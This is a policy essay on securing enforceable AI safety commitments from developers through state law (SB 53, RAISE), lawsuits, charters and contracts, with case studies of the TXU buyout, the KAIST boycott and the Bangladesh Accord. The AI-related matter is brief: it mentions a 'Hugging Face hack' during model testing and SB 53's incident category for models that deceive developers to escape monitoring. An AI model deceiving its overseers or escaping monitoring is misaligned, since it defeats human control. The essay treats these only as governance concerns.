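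California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants a court order against the practices, the surrender of any profits they produced, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalty would be trivial for one violation but could be large if the court counted every misleading statement to every user. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

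Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet this test by showing it had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. An AI safety group that had to divert staff to correct a developer's false claims might also qualify. It could seek a court order to stop the claims, but not civil penalties. Some groups have already asked courts for much more. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California's suit, asking for a halt to further AI development.

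Deception law can discourage companies from making safety promises, because a company that makes none can't be penalized for breaking them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A developer that takes this advice may publish fewer or vaguer promises. A group with something to trade can respond by making publication part of the deal, so that the developer answers to the group under the contract and to regulators for what it told the public.

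### State laws that enforce a developer's own framework

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published safety framework, whether or not anyone was misled. The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

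If the developer in the invented case committed to outside testing in its framework, the state could penalise it for skipping a test. This commitment is worth asking for, but it has two weaknesses. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require the developer to use any. The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A contract can fix the second weakness if the developer promises not to remove the testing clause without the group's consent.

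The penalty is also small. A developer that can save $300 million by skipping a test won't be deterred by a $1 million fine, unless a court finds a great many violations. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

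Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face hack might have qualified under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring and so materially increase catastrophic risk. That heading excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could dispute whether the hack qualified.

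Outsiders have little power under SB 53. They can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so they may never learn what the office did. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) states that outsiders can't sue over violations. Employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents can sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and can recover their legal fees if they win.

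Nobody appears to have sued for an SB 53 penalty by mid-November 2026. California's case against OpenAI rests on older laws, though the state might be able to add breaches of SB 53 through the ban on unlawful business practices. The known accusations of SB 53 violations come from outsiders and seem not to have led to formal proceedings. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it.

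In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made a more detailed accusation. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* explains that OpenAI's framework of May 2026 names four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and provides for a risk level from one to three for each. The Midas Project says that OpenAI published no such levels for GPT-6 Astra or two earlier releases. OpenAI replies that it assessed the models under another of its policies, the Preparedness Framework, and complied with the law. The Midas Project objects that this policy has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could have made its promise clearer by specifying which document must contain the risk levels, and by when.

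New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE requires incident reports within 72 hours but, like SB 53, lost its requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition. Developers need only disclose whether they used any.

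According to CSIS, Illinois SB 315 would make outside evaluation mandatory, whereas a group in California or New York still has to bargain for it. Illinois bills passed by the end of May normally take effect the following January, in this case January 2027, but a bill can set its own dates, and audit duties often start later than the rest of a law. Before trading anything for testing, a group should check when the evaluation requirement takes effect. A promise to do what the law already requires adds little, and courts generally don't accept it as consideration, so the developer has to promise something beyond the statute.

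### Charters and trusts

Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations. Their charters name a public purpose, and under Delaware law their directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of the people the company affects. This makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it gives the public no right to make directors do so. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At a valuation of $500 billion, that is a stake of $10 billion. In a listed company, they need only 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A stock-market listing could therefore give a well-funded advocacy group the right to sue, though judges give directors wide discretion.

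Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety. An outside group can try to persuade them to do so, and may find them sympathetic, but it has no right to make them act. As Anthropic's lawyers described the arrangement in 2023, the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

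A charter or trust could do more if the developer put a specific promise in it. Shareholders would have to vote to remove a charter clause requiring outside testing, which is harder than changing a policy on a website. The group still could not sue over the clause without owning shares or having a separate contract. Public officials can sometimes enforce commitments that outsiders can't, such as the undertakings OpenAI gave attorneys general in its 2025 restructuring.

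### What supporters may not trade

Many of the groups that might bargain with developers are charities, and US tax law bans charities from supporting or opposing candidates for public office. A charity that breaks the ban can lose its tax exemption. A charity therefore can't offer to help re-elect a senator who is friendly to a developer, however good the safety promise in return. It may endorse a bill or a ballot measure, because tax law treats both as lobbying, which charities can do within limits. Under one common method of measuring lobbying, a charity may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on it and a declining share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year on lobbying. A charity must also serve public rather than private interests, so it should be able to explain why the testing promise justified helping a company get its bill.

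Individuals and groups that may campaign in federal elections can spend unlimited money on independent advertisements, but if they plan the spending with a candidate, the law treats it as a contribution. Individuals can contribute only a few thousand dollars per election, and corporations, including incorporated advocacy groups, can contribute nothing from their own funds. A group and a developer can agree to back the same candidate, but they risk breaking the law once the candidate's staff suggest where the money should go. Ballot measures have no candidate, so contribution limits don't apply to them, though donors usually have to be disclosed.

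California makes it a crime for the sponsor of a ballot measure to obtain money or anything of value for abandoning it. The legislature probably did not intend this to cover a safety commitment that benefits the public, but it may have intended it to cover a developer's donation to the sponsor's organisation. A sponsor who wants to trade a withdrawal for a commitment should take no money and get legal advice first.

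Bribery law applies once an official becomes a party to the deal. The group and the developer can agree to support a legislator's bill together, but neither can offer her something of value in return for her vote. If the offer is a campaign contribution, federal prosecutors generally have to prove an explicit bargain, so a written deal would be especially unwise. California also forbids legislators to promise a vote in exchange for another member's vote. Read literally, this rule makes the last section's trade between a spring bill and an autumn bill a crime. Prosecutors seem to leave ordinary legislative compromise alone, but a written agreement to swap votes would be risky.

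Consumers have much more freedom. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), the Supreme Court considered a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by black residents seeking racial equality. State courts had ordered the organisers to pay the merchants for their lost business. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution protects a peaceful political boycott and that the organisers could be liable only for losses caused by violence. Customers who leave an AI developer over its safety record, and say what would bring them back, are well within this protection.

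The protection is weaker for people who boycott to raise their own income. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers had engaged in price-fixing when they jointly refused court-appointed cases until the government raised their fees. Independent AI auditors who refused to work for a developer until it accepted outside testing might face the same objection, because the testing would bring them business. Federal labour law also forbids unions to pressure a neutral business, such as a developer's cloud supplier, in order to influence the developer.

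Voters can legally agree to swap votes, at least in the western states. Before the 2000 presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states, so that each could vote for the other's candidate. California threatened to prosecute, and the sites closed. In Porter v. Bowen (2007), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protected the swaps, which were unenforceable and involved no money. A safety group could probably run a similar exchange, but it can't sell the resulting votes to a developer, because paying people to vote a certain way is a crime.

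Antitrust law creates the hardest problem because it hinders promises that depend on rivals making the same promise. Competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists agreed pauses among the useful ways for AI companies to cooperate, but also lists restricting output among the main legal concerns. He adds that even a poorly founded fear of lawsuits can deter cooperation, and argues for legislation and official guidance to protect it.

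Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among developers to pause because racing is dangerous seems uncomfortably similar. Shared testing standards are easier to defend because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it, and the standards may help customers compare products.

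A court may infer that developers agreed with each other even if each signed only with an outside group. This could happen if the research group signs identical contracts with three developers, and each contract takes effect only when the other developers sign. It would be safer for the group to negotiate separately and make each contract independent of the others, but then the developers lose the assurance that their competitors will also be bound, which made them willing to sign. A law that binds all of them solves this, and companies are generally allowed to lobby for one together even if it would restrict competition.

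### A model agreement

The clauses below are an illustration for the invented case and have no standing as legal advice. They use the shorter test.

- The act promised. The developer will not release a new model, or let it operate inside the company with access to the internet, until the testers have had seven full days with it. It will publish this promise and include it in its safety framework.
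- The monitor. The group chooses an independent laboratory, which the developer may reject once for a conflict of interest. A fund that the developer pays into each year in advance covers the cost. The laboratory keeps trade secrets confidential but may publish its safety findings.
- The trigger. The developer is in breach if it releases or connects a model without the laboratory's certificate that the seven days have passed. If the testers are unavailable, the laboratory has two days to replace them, after which the developer may proceed.
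- The remedy. An arbitrator must rule within 48 hours of a complaint and can order the developer to withhold or withdraw the model. The group need not provide security. The arbitrator publishes every ruling. For each breach, a bank also pays $20 million from a letter of credit to a fund for testing the model and warning its users, and the developer must restore the full amount within ten days.
- The rule for changes. Both sides must agree to any change in writing and publish it with their reasons. The agreement lasts for five years, and it binds any company that buys the developer or takes over its models. A rival's progress does not suspend it.
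- The support owed in return. Within a week of signing, the group will publicly endorse the bill and disclose this agreement. It will testify for the bill once if a committee invites it. It does not promise that the bill will pass, it will not support any candidate, and it may criticise the developer on any subject. If the developer breaches, the group may withdraw its endorsement and say why.

The developer would probably object most to the ban on connecting models to the internet, because companies use new models internally well before release. But a promise that covered only public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which happened during testing. If the ban pushed the developer's expected loss above the 100 it gains from the endorsement, the group would have to offer more support or accept a shorter test for internal use.

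## Expert endorsement in the TXU buyout and expert boycott of KAIST

Some outside groups have little to trade except expert approval. In 2007, two environmental groups endorsed the takeover of TXU, a Texas power company, in exchange for promises about coal plants and carbon emissions. In 2018, AI researchers refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, until its president made a promise about weapons.

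### Why TXU's buyers wanted approval

In 2006, TXU, the largest power producer in Texas, announced plans for 11 new coal-fired units. Frontline's *The TXU Takeover* describes how two national environmental groups, Environmental Defense and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), brought together mayors, ranchers and consumers to oppose the plan. Environmental Defense also sued TXU in federal court and ran an advertising campaign.

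Many shareholders also worried about the plan's expense and risk, which drove TXU's share price down from more than $67 to about $53, according to The Electricity Forum's *45 billion dollar utility sale an environmental watershed*, a press account of the negotiations. The fall attracted two private equity firms, Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and Texas Pacific Group, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. They approached TXU in January 2007 and eventually agreed to pay $45 billion, including debt, in what was then the largest buyout of its kind.

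Opponents had several chances to stop a deal that size, because shareholders and federal regulators had to approve it and the state might also step in. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility sale is boon for green activists* quotes an energy expert who thought the deal would be "dead on arrival" at the Texas utility commission. People involved in the talks said neither firm wanted to become an "enemy combatant" of the environmental groups. The groups' endorsement would deprive the deal's opponents of one of their best arguments, though it would not bind any regulator.

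### The talks

The buyers' negotiator was William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency then working for Texas Pacific. About two weeks before the deal became public, he began telephoning environmentalists. NRDC (2007) claims its climate director, David Hawkins, got the first call. Reilly also called Fred Krupp, the president of Environmental Defense, and told him the buyers would go ahead only if they could remake TXU as a "green" company. In return, he wanted the groups' support.

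On Wednesday 21 February, Jim Marston, who led Environmental Defense's campaign in Texas, met the buyers in San Francisco. They negotiated from 8 a.m. until 1 a.m. the next day and agreed on a ten-point plan. TXU's directors accepted the buyout that Sunday. The companies announced it on Monday, with both groups' endorsements in the press release.

In a radio interview, Michigan Public's *How Environmentalists Shaped TXU Deal* (2007), Krupp said that Environmental Defense, for its part, agreed to settle its lawsuit over a unit at Sandow, to be positive about the deal, and to introduce the buyers to the people fighting two more units, at Oak Grove, in court. He said the deal's environmental features made it easy to be positive, which may be true, but the buyers could not have got the same praise from a public relations firm.

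### The promises and who could enforce them

The buyers promised to build only three of the 11 coal units. Environmental Defense's *Pressure, Buyout Halts TXU Coal Buildout in Texas* (2007) lists the other terms. The company would drop its plans for coal plants in other states, support a mandatory federal cap on carbon emissions, and cut its own emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. It would also double its spending on energy efficiency, double its purchases of wind power, and set up an advisory board on sustainable energy, with Marston as a member.

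These promises reached the public through press releases that gave neither group a right to enforce them. Facing South's *Bought-out TXU scraps plans for 8 coal plants, but environmental concerns remain* (2007) reports that the Associated Press called the deal nonbinding. In the blog post *TXU deal goes down* (2007), an outside critic of coal plants asked to see the actual agreement.

The parties described the carbon promise in three different ways. Environmental Defense announced a cut to 1990 levels by 2020. NRDC's *Record TXU Buyout Includes Unprecedented Global Warming, Emissions Plan* (2007) said only that the company would "aim to limit" its emissions and reduce them over time. The companies' announcement, TXU (2007), mentioned neither 1990 nor 2020. It promised continued efforts to reduce emissions "meaningfully", and its only figure was an improvement of up to 2 per cent in the efficiency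 of its power stations. A single signed text would have shown which version the buyers had accepted, so it was reasonable to ask for one. Environmental Defense was in a good position to do so, because giving up a lawsuit is the kind of consideration that makes a contract enforceable.

The promise about the coal units was clearer, but it depended on the takeover. TXU asked the state to pause its permit applications for up to six months and said it would withdraw them once the deal closed. The Austin Chronicle's *TXU* (2007) read this as a warning to Texans that the plants would come back if anyone blocked the buyout. TXU used the promise to win over politicians. In a securities filing, it matched a list of legislators' goals with the deal's benefits and noted that the cut to three units would hold "so long as the transaction closes". This condition put pressure on the deal's opponents, because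 blocking the buyout could revive the other eight units.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas did make some of the buyers' other promises binding. Its *Order on Rehearing*, signed in April 2008, required the company to report every year on its compliance. But the commission had decided that it could enforce only commitments directly related to the public utility, meaning TXU's power-line business, so the order contains nothing about coal units or carbon targets.

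The order does cover energy efficiency. The buyers had advertised $400 million of spending over five years. The order required at least $200 million on top of what customers were already paying for through their bills, which, according to the order, would roughly double existing spending. About half of the $400 million therefore seems to have been money the company would have spent anyway.

Neither environmental group was a party to the commission's case. Two lesser-known groups, Texas Ratepayers' Organization to Save Energy and Texas Legal Services Center, took part and signed the settlement behind the order, *Docket No. 34077*. It set aside $16 million for programmes serving low-income customers, with a fixed annual sum for insulating homes and a duty to report on results. They got a smaller promise than Environmental Defense did, but a public body could enforce it.

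### Objections from groups outside the talks

Public Citizen, a consumer group that had fought the coal plan, welcomed the cancellation of the eight units but said that the three remaining units were the dirtiest in the plan. It also pointed out that other companies had proposed eight more coal plants in Texas, which the deal did not affect.

Laura Miller, the mayor of Dallas, who led a coalition of cities against the plants, was angrier. She complained that Environmental Defense had "blessed" the two Oak Grove units without the authority to do so. Her coalition had a strong case against them. According to news reports quoted by North Texas Liberal (2007), two administrative judges had recommended that the state refuse Oak Grove's permit because TXU had not shown that it could meet emissions limits. Opponents feared that the plant would release 1,440 pounds of mercury a year.

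Environmental Defense had not promised to end anyone else's lawsuit, and could not have. In July 2007 two coalitions, one of which included Dallas and Houston, sued to overturn the Oak Grove permit. The buyers had made peace with two national groups but not with the people who lived near the plant. Even so, the neighbours had a legitimate complaint about the endorsement, because when a respected group praises a package, it lends credibility to everything in it, including the parts its allies are still fighting. This hurts the allies somewhat, and they have no say in the endorsement.

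### What became of the promises

The takeover closed on 10 October 2007. Five days later the company's generating business, renamed Luminant, ended the eight permit applications (Luminant 2007). It also applied to join the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups campaigning for the federal carbon cap, which Congress never passed.

The company went ahead with the three units it had kept. Luminant (2008) reported 2,200 megawatts of coal-fired capacity under construction, due to start running in 2009 and 2010.

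The buyers had borrowed heavily, and the business did badly. *From Historic Buyout to Bankruptcy* (Schmitjans, 2025) lists the financial crisis and the shale gas boom, which pushed down electricity prices, among the causes. The company, by then called Energy Future Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in 2014, six years before the deadline for the carbon target. In bankruptcy, creditors with enforceable claims compete for what is left. The environmental groups had no such claim, because announcing a target in a press release does not create a debt. A safety group that deals with a heavily indebted AI developer should expect the same outcome unless it has a contract and, preferably, money already set aside with a third party.

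### The deal or the gas price?

Falling gas prices cannot explain why the buyers dropped eight coal units in February 2007, because they expected gas prices to rise. The price of gas largely set the price of electricity in Texas, so a company that burned cheap coal would earn more as gas became more expensive. IEEE Spectrum's *Famed Texas Energy Takeover Runs into Heavy Weather* quotes a New York Times description of the buyout as "a gargantuan bet that natural gas prices would keep climbing".

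The buyers had other reasons to cancel the units. Cancelling them freed billions of dollars for other projects or for financing the takeover. Wall Street sceptics suggested that building fewer plants would also raise electricity prices, and so increase profits from the plants TXU already owned. Before the deal, TXU's board had been privately considering dropping part of the plan. David Gardiner, who ran an environmental research firm, told InvestmentNews for its article *Environmentalists may gain clout in buyouts* that the original plan was financially flawed.

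Krupp's account also suggests that the biggest concession did not come from the negotiations. He said Reilly offered to withdraw eight applications "from the first phone call". NRDC credits Hawkins with the cut. Hawkins says he heard from the buyers before Krupp did, so he may have influenced the offer Krupp received. But the buyers had reportedly been working on a greener strategy with their bank, Goldman Sachs, before either man got a call.

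The groups probably achieved more through their earlier campaign than through the bargaining. The campaign helped make the coal plan a liability for shareholders and gave the buyers a reason to want the groups' approval. Krupp counted the 1990 target among the biggest things his group got in the bargaining, but the parties described that promise in three different ways and nobody could enforce it.

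Gas prices matter more to what would have happened later without the deal. They collapsed from the second half of 2008, making new coal plants in Texas a poor investment. Luminant closed the new Sandow coal unit in early 2018, after less than ten years, because the unit could not compete with cheap gas. The same collapse would probably have led TXU to cancel any of the eight units it had not yet started to build. But if TXU had started some of them in 2007, it would have spent much of the money by the time prices fell, and it might well have finished them. A reasonable guess is that the deal prevented a few coal units from being built and running for some years, and that low gas prices would have stopped the rest.

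### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Fortune (2018) cites local news reports that the centre would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, started asking KAIST about the centre in early March. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reports that he was still waiting for clear answers a month later.

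On 4 April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott in an *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and academics from Cambridge, Cornell and Berkeley. They would not visit KAIST, host visitors from KAIST or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

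The threat was credible because each signatory could carry it out alone, simply by turning down invitations. The organiser of a consumer boycott, by contrast, depends on strangers to stop buying. The researchers also had little to lose, since most could presumably find collaborators elsewhere. It is less clear how much losing 50 collaborators would have hurt a large university. The publicity may have worried KAIST more, especially with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons due to start the following Monday. Walsh told the Future of Life Institute (2018), which published the letter, that he hoped the boycott would add urgency to those talks.

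Shin replied almost at once, telling the signatories that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", as The Korea Times (2018) reported. KAIST also said that it would not do research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh first said that the reply left some questions unanswered, but after he consulted the other signatories, they accepted it. Crowder (2018) reported the end of the boycott in an article dated 6 April, two days after the letter came out.

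The signatories got the assurance they had asked for, but they had not asked KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. One of the centre's four main projects was navigation software for an unmanned submarine. Whether developing it would break the promise depends on the meaning of "meaningful human control", which the letter's demand did not define. Walsh doubted that people could keep such control over an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission, according to IFLScience's *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling for Boycott of South Korean University*. KAIST could have finished the software and honestly believed that it had kept its promise.

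The signatories also demanded assurances but not inspections. Press reports from the week of the boycott cannot show whether KAIST complied afterwards, and it is unclear whether anyone checked. Military research is usually secret, so an outsider would have struggled to check without KAIST's help. The letter could have requested a yearly list of the centre's projects or a visit by two signatories. KAIST might have agreed, since the UN talks were a few days away and the world's press was watching.

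### How the two promises compare

TXU's promise about its coal units was much more precise than KAIST's promise about weapons. A permit application is either pending or withdrawn, and anyone can ask the state which. The environmental groups could not have forced TXU to withdraw the applications, but they would have known immediately if it hadn't. When AI safety groups can't get enforceable promises, they should look for ones that are this easy to check, such as a promise to withdraw an application to build a data centre.

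Both promises were also easy to keep. Dropping the coal units saved the buyers money, and KAIST gave up nothing if, as it claimed, it had never meant to build such weapons. Promises like these need no penalty to enforce them, so the cases don't show that expert approval can hold a developer to a harder one, such as delaying a model while a rival catches up. The promise to cut TXU's emissions to 1990 levels would have been a better test, but the company went bankrupt long before the deadline.

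The environmental groups had the most leverage between February and October 2007, while the buyers still needed approval. NRDC used that time to press for more. In March the buyers announced that they would seek bids for two plants that would capture their carbon dioxide, and NRDC's *TXU Unveils Plan for Two New Power Plants* (2007) presented this as a result of the group's continuing pressure. Environmental Defense was still praising the deal when shareholders voted for it in September. After the takeover closed, the groups could still criticise the company but could no longer threaten the deal, and the company had not yet withdrawn the eight applications.

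Holding back the endorsement until TXU withdrew its permit applications would not have worked. The buyers wanted the endorsement to help them close the deal, and TXU's shareholders would not have wanted to give up the permits before they were sure of being paid. But TXU could have signed the withdrawal letters in February and left them with a lawyer to send to the state on the day the takeover closed. An AI developer that promises to do something after a merger or a vote could make the same arrangement, if a signed document can carry out the promised act.

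The fifty KAIST signatories kept more of their leverage because they could resume their boycott at any time. But they would first have to learn that KAIST had broken its promise, and then agree that it had. They could easily disagree about whether a submarine, for example, was under "meaningful human control," because they never settled what that phrase meant.

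## The Bangladesh Accord, a safety contract with outside enforcement

In 2013, unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract covering the factories that made the brands' clothes. It provided for independent inspections and a right to take a company that broke its promises to arbitration, neither of which Environmental Defense or the KAIST signatories ever obtained.

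### Leverage after Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed a bank, shops and several garment factories. The next day the bank and shops stayed closed, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) notes that auditors had checked two of the factories against an industry code shortly before. Brands had long relied on such audits to show that they looked after workers, so a promise of more audits would hardly have been credible.

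Labour groups had already drafted an alternative. In 2012, the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium worked with Bangladeshi unions on a building-safety agreement, but it needed four companies to sign before it took effect, and too few did. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to the text, then announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its factories itself. Three weeks after the collapse, two global union federations, IndustriALL for garment workers and UNI for shop workers, signed a new version. If labour groups had started drafting only after the disaster, the public might have lost interest before they finished. AI safety groups could likewise have a contract ready before the next serious incident.

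The unions had little power inside the factories. Even two years later, Bangladesh had only 437 registered factory unions for at least 4,500 garment factories, and many of the unions barely functioned. An earlier study by Reinecke and Donaghey looks at how unions, which could negotiate for workers, combined their leverage with consumer campaigners, who could reach the brands' customers.

The Accord doesn't specify what the brands would get in return. The unions did not promise to praise them or to stop campaigning, so the idea that the brands traded safety for support is only an inference. Still, a brand that signed could tell its customers that unions were helping to run its safety programme, while brands that set up a rival scheme without unions faced student protests in the United States. The Accord also bound competing brands that signed. Forty brands signed at first and 220 had joined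 by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history published by the Accord's successor, the International Accord. A brand that spent money on safer factories therefore had less reason to fear that its rivals would undercut it.

### How the contract worked

The brands signed with the two federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses. Neither the factory owners nor the government of Bangladesh was a party. A steering committee of three brand representatives and three union representatives ran the programme, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency.

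The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required each brand to ensure inspections, repairs and fire-safety training at factories making at least 30 per cent of its Bangladeshi output. The brand's other major suppliers got inspections and repairs, and the two groups together had to account for at least 65 per cent of that output. The remaining factories got a limited first inspection and had to make repairs if inspectors found a high risk.

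The committee appointed a chief inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The brands paid for the inspections, but neither they nor the committee could interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. A brand could submit its own inspections if the inspector thought them good enough, but the inspector's staff still had to visit each factory at least once. An AI developer that pays for outside testing could accept almost the same terms.

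The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it along with the repair plan. The inspector could also publicly name factories that were slow to make repairs. But the committee kept secret which brands bought from which factories, so the public couldn't tell which brands to blame when a factory still had no safe exit.

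When the inspector ordered repairs, the brand had to require the factory to make them by fixed deadlines. If the factory refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. If the factory closed for repairs, the brand had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months. The threat of losing customers probably mattered more to most factories than arbitration, because their owners hadn't signed the Accord and an arbitrator had no power over them.

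The brands also had to make the repairs affordable. They could pay higher prices, lend money, invest jointly or pay for the work directly. For two years they had to keep their orders from the main factories at or above the previous year's level, but only if the business remained "commercially viable", which gave a reluctant brand some room to argue for ordering less. Each brand also contributed up to $500,000 a year to run the programme.

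Workers could complain to the inspector in confidence, and the brands had to require factories to let workers refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think was unsafe. According to Donaghey and Reinecke, a factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns could no longer supply any of the brands in the Accord. A factory that retaliated therefore risked losing much more business than if each brand had decided for itself whether to drop it.

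If a union accused a brand of breaking the contract, the steering committee had 21 days to decide the dispute by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the ruling. The enforcement clause relied on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration rulings.

### Two brands in arbitration

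In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague. They accused each brand of failing to make its suppliers complete repairs on time, and of failing to negotiate terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. The court's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records that the unions wanted one brand to put the cost of the repairs into escrow and to pay workers extra for the danger. They sought similar orders against the other. Both brands denied the claims.

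The steering committee had already considered both complaints without reaching a majority. According to the minutes, the committee's three union members found the second complaint justified and its three brand members did not. The brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration, because the contract allowed an appeal only from a committee decision and a deadlock was not a decision. If that argument had succeeded, the brand members could have blocked almost any case by voting together.

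The arbitrators rejected it in September 2017. They said that the contract didn't require a decision to take any particular form, and that a long written judgment was unlikely to be required within a 21-day limit. The committee had also investigated both complaints and told the brands the outcome in writing. The ruling was sensible, but the unions could have avoided the argument, and probably some months of delay, with a clause letting either side go to arbitration after 21 days whatever the committee did.

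The arbitration clause had other gaps. It referred to a model law, which is a template for national legislation, and did not say where a case would be heard or who would administer it. One brand said these gaps might make the clause unworkable but agreed to arbitrate this one dispute under a standard set of rules. A less cooperative company could have fought for a long time over where to hold the case. The Accord's 2018 successor named both the place and the institution.

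The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret. They refused complete confidentiality because the Accord affected more than 1,600 factories and two million workers, but they also gave weight to the clause keeping the link between brands and factories confidential. So customers never learned which brands the unions had accused, and neither brand risked a boycott over the case.

Both brands settled before the main hearing, due in March 2018. *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018) dates the settlements to 15 December 2017 and 18 January 2018. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to fix hazards in its suppliers' factories, according to *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). IndustriALL said the other settlement would make "substantial funds" available for repairs. But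 when both cases closed, IndustriALL (2018) put the brands' payments at "more than US$2.3 million", so either the second brand paid little or the total leaves out its share.

The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract. The settlements show that unions could use the contract to get money from a reluctant company, but the $2.3 million settlement is less than the $2.5 million the largest brands could owe in ordinary fees over five years. If the settlement only covered repairs the brand should have helped pay for anyway, any breach cost the brand little beyond its legal fees.

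The cases were also slow. The first settlement came 17 months after the unions filed, and an AI developer might release several new models in that time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) shows that the unions also had to deposit €150,000 at the start to cover their half of the tribunal's costs in the two cases, not including any lawyers' fees.

### The brands that refused to be bound

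Gap, Walmart and some other American companies declined to sign the Accord because it was legally binding. In July 2013 they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories, trained workers and published reports. Donaghey and Reinecke describe the main differences between the Accord and the Alliance.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 200 brands, two global union federations, eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America |
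| Control | Brands and unions equally, with an ILO chair | A board dominated by business, with unions as advisers |
| What a brand could be held to | Repairs, help with costs, order volumes, fees | Fees |
| Highest annual fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

The Alliance's highest fee was twice the Accord's, so its members don't seem to have stayed out of the Accord to save on fees. They presumably wanted to avoid a promise that a union could enforce. Walmart had already seen that a voluntary promise carried much less legal risk. When labour advocates sued it in California over breaches of its code of conduct for suppliers, Walmart said that the code existed to protect its own reputation, so the workers had no right to sue.

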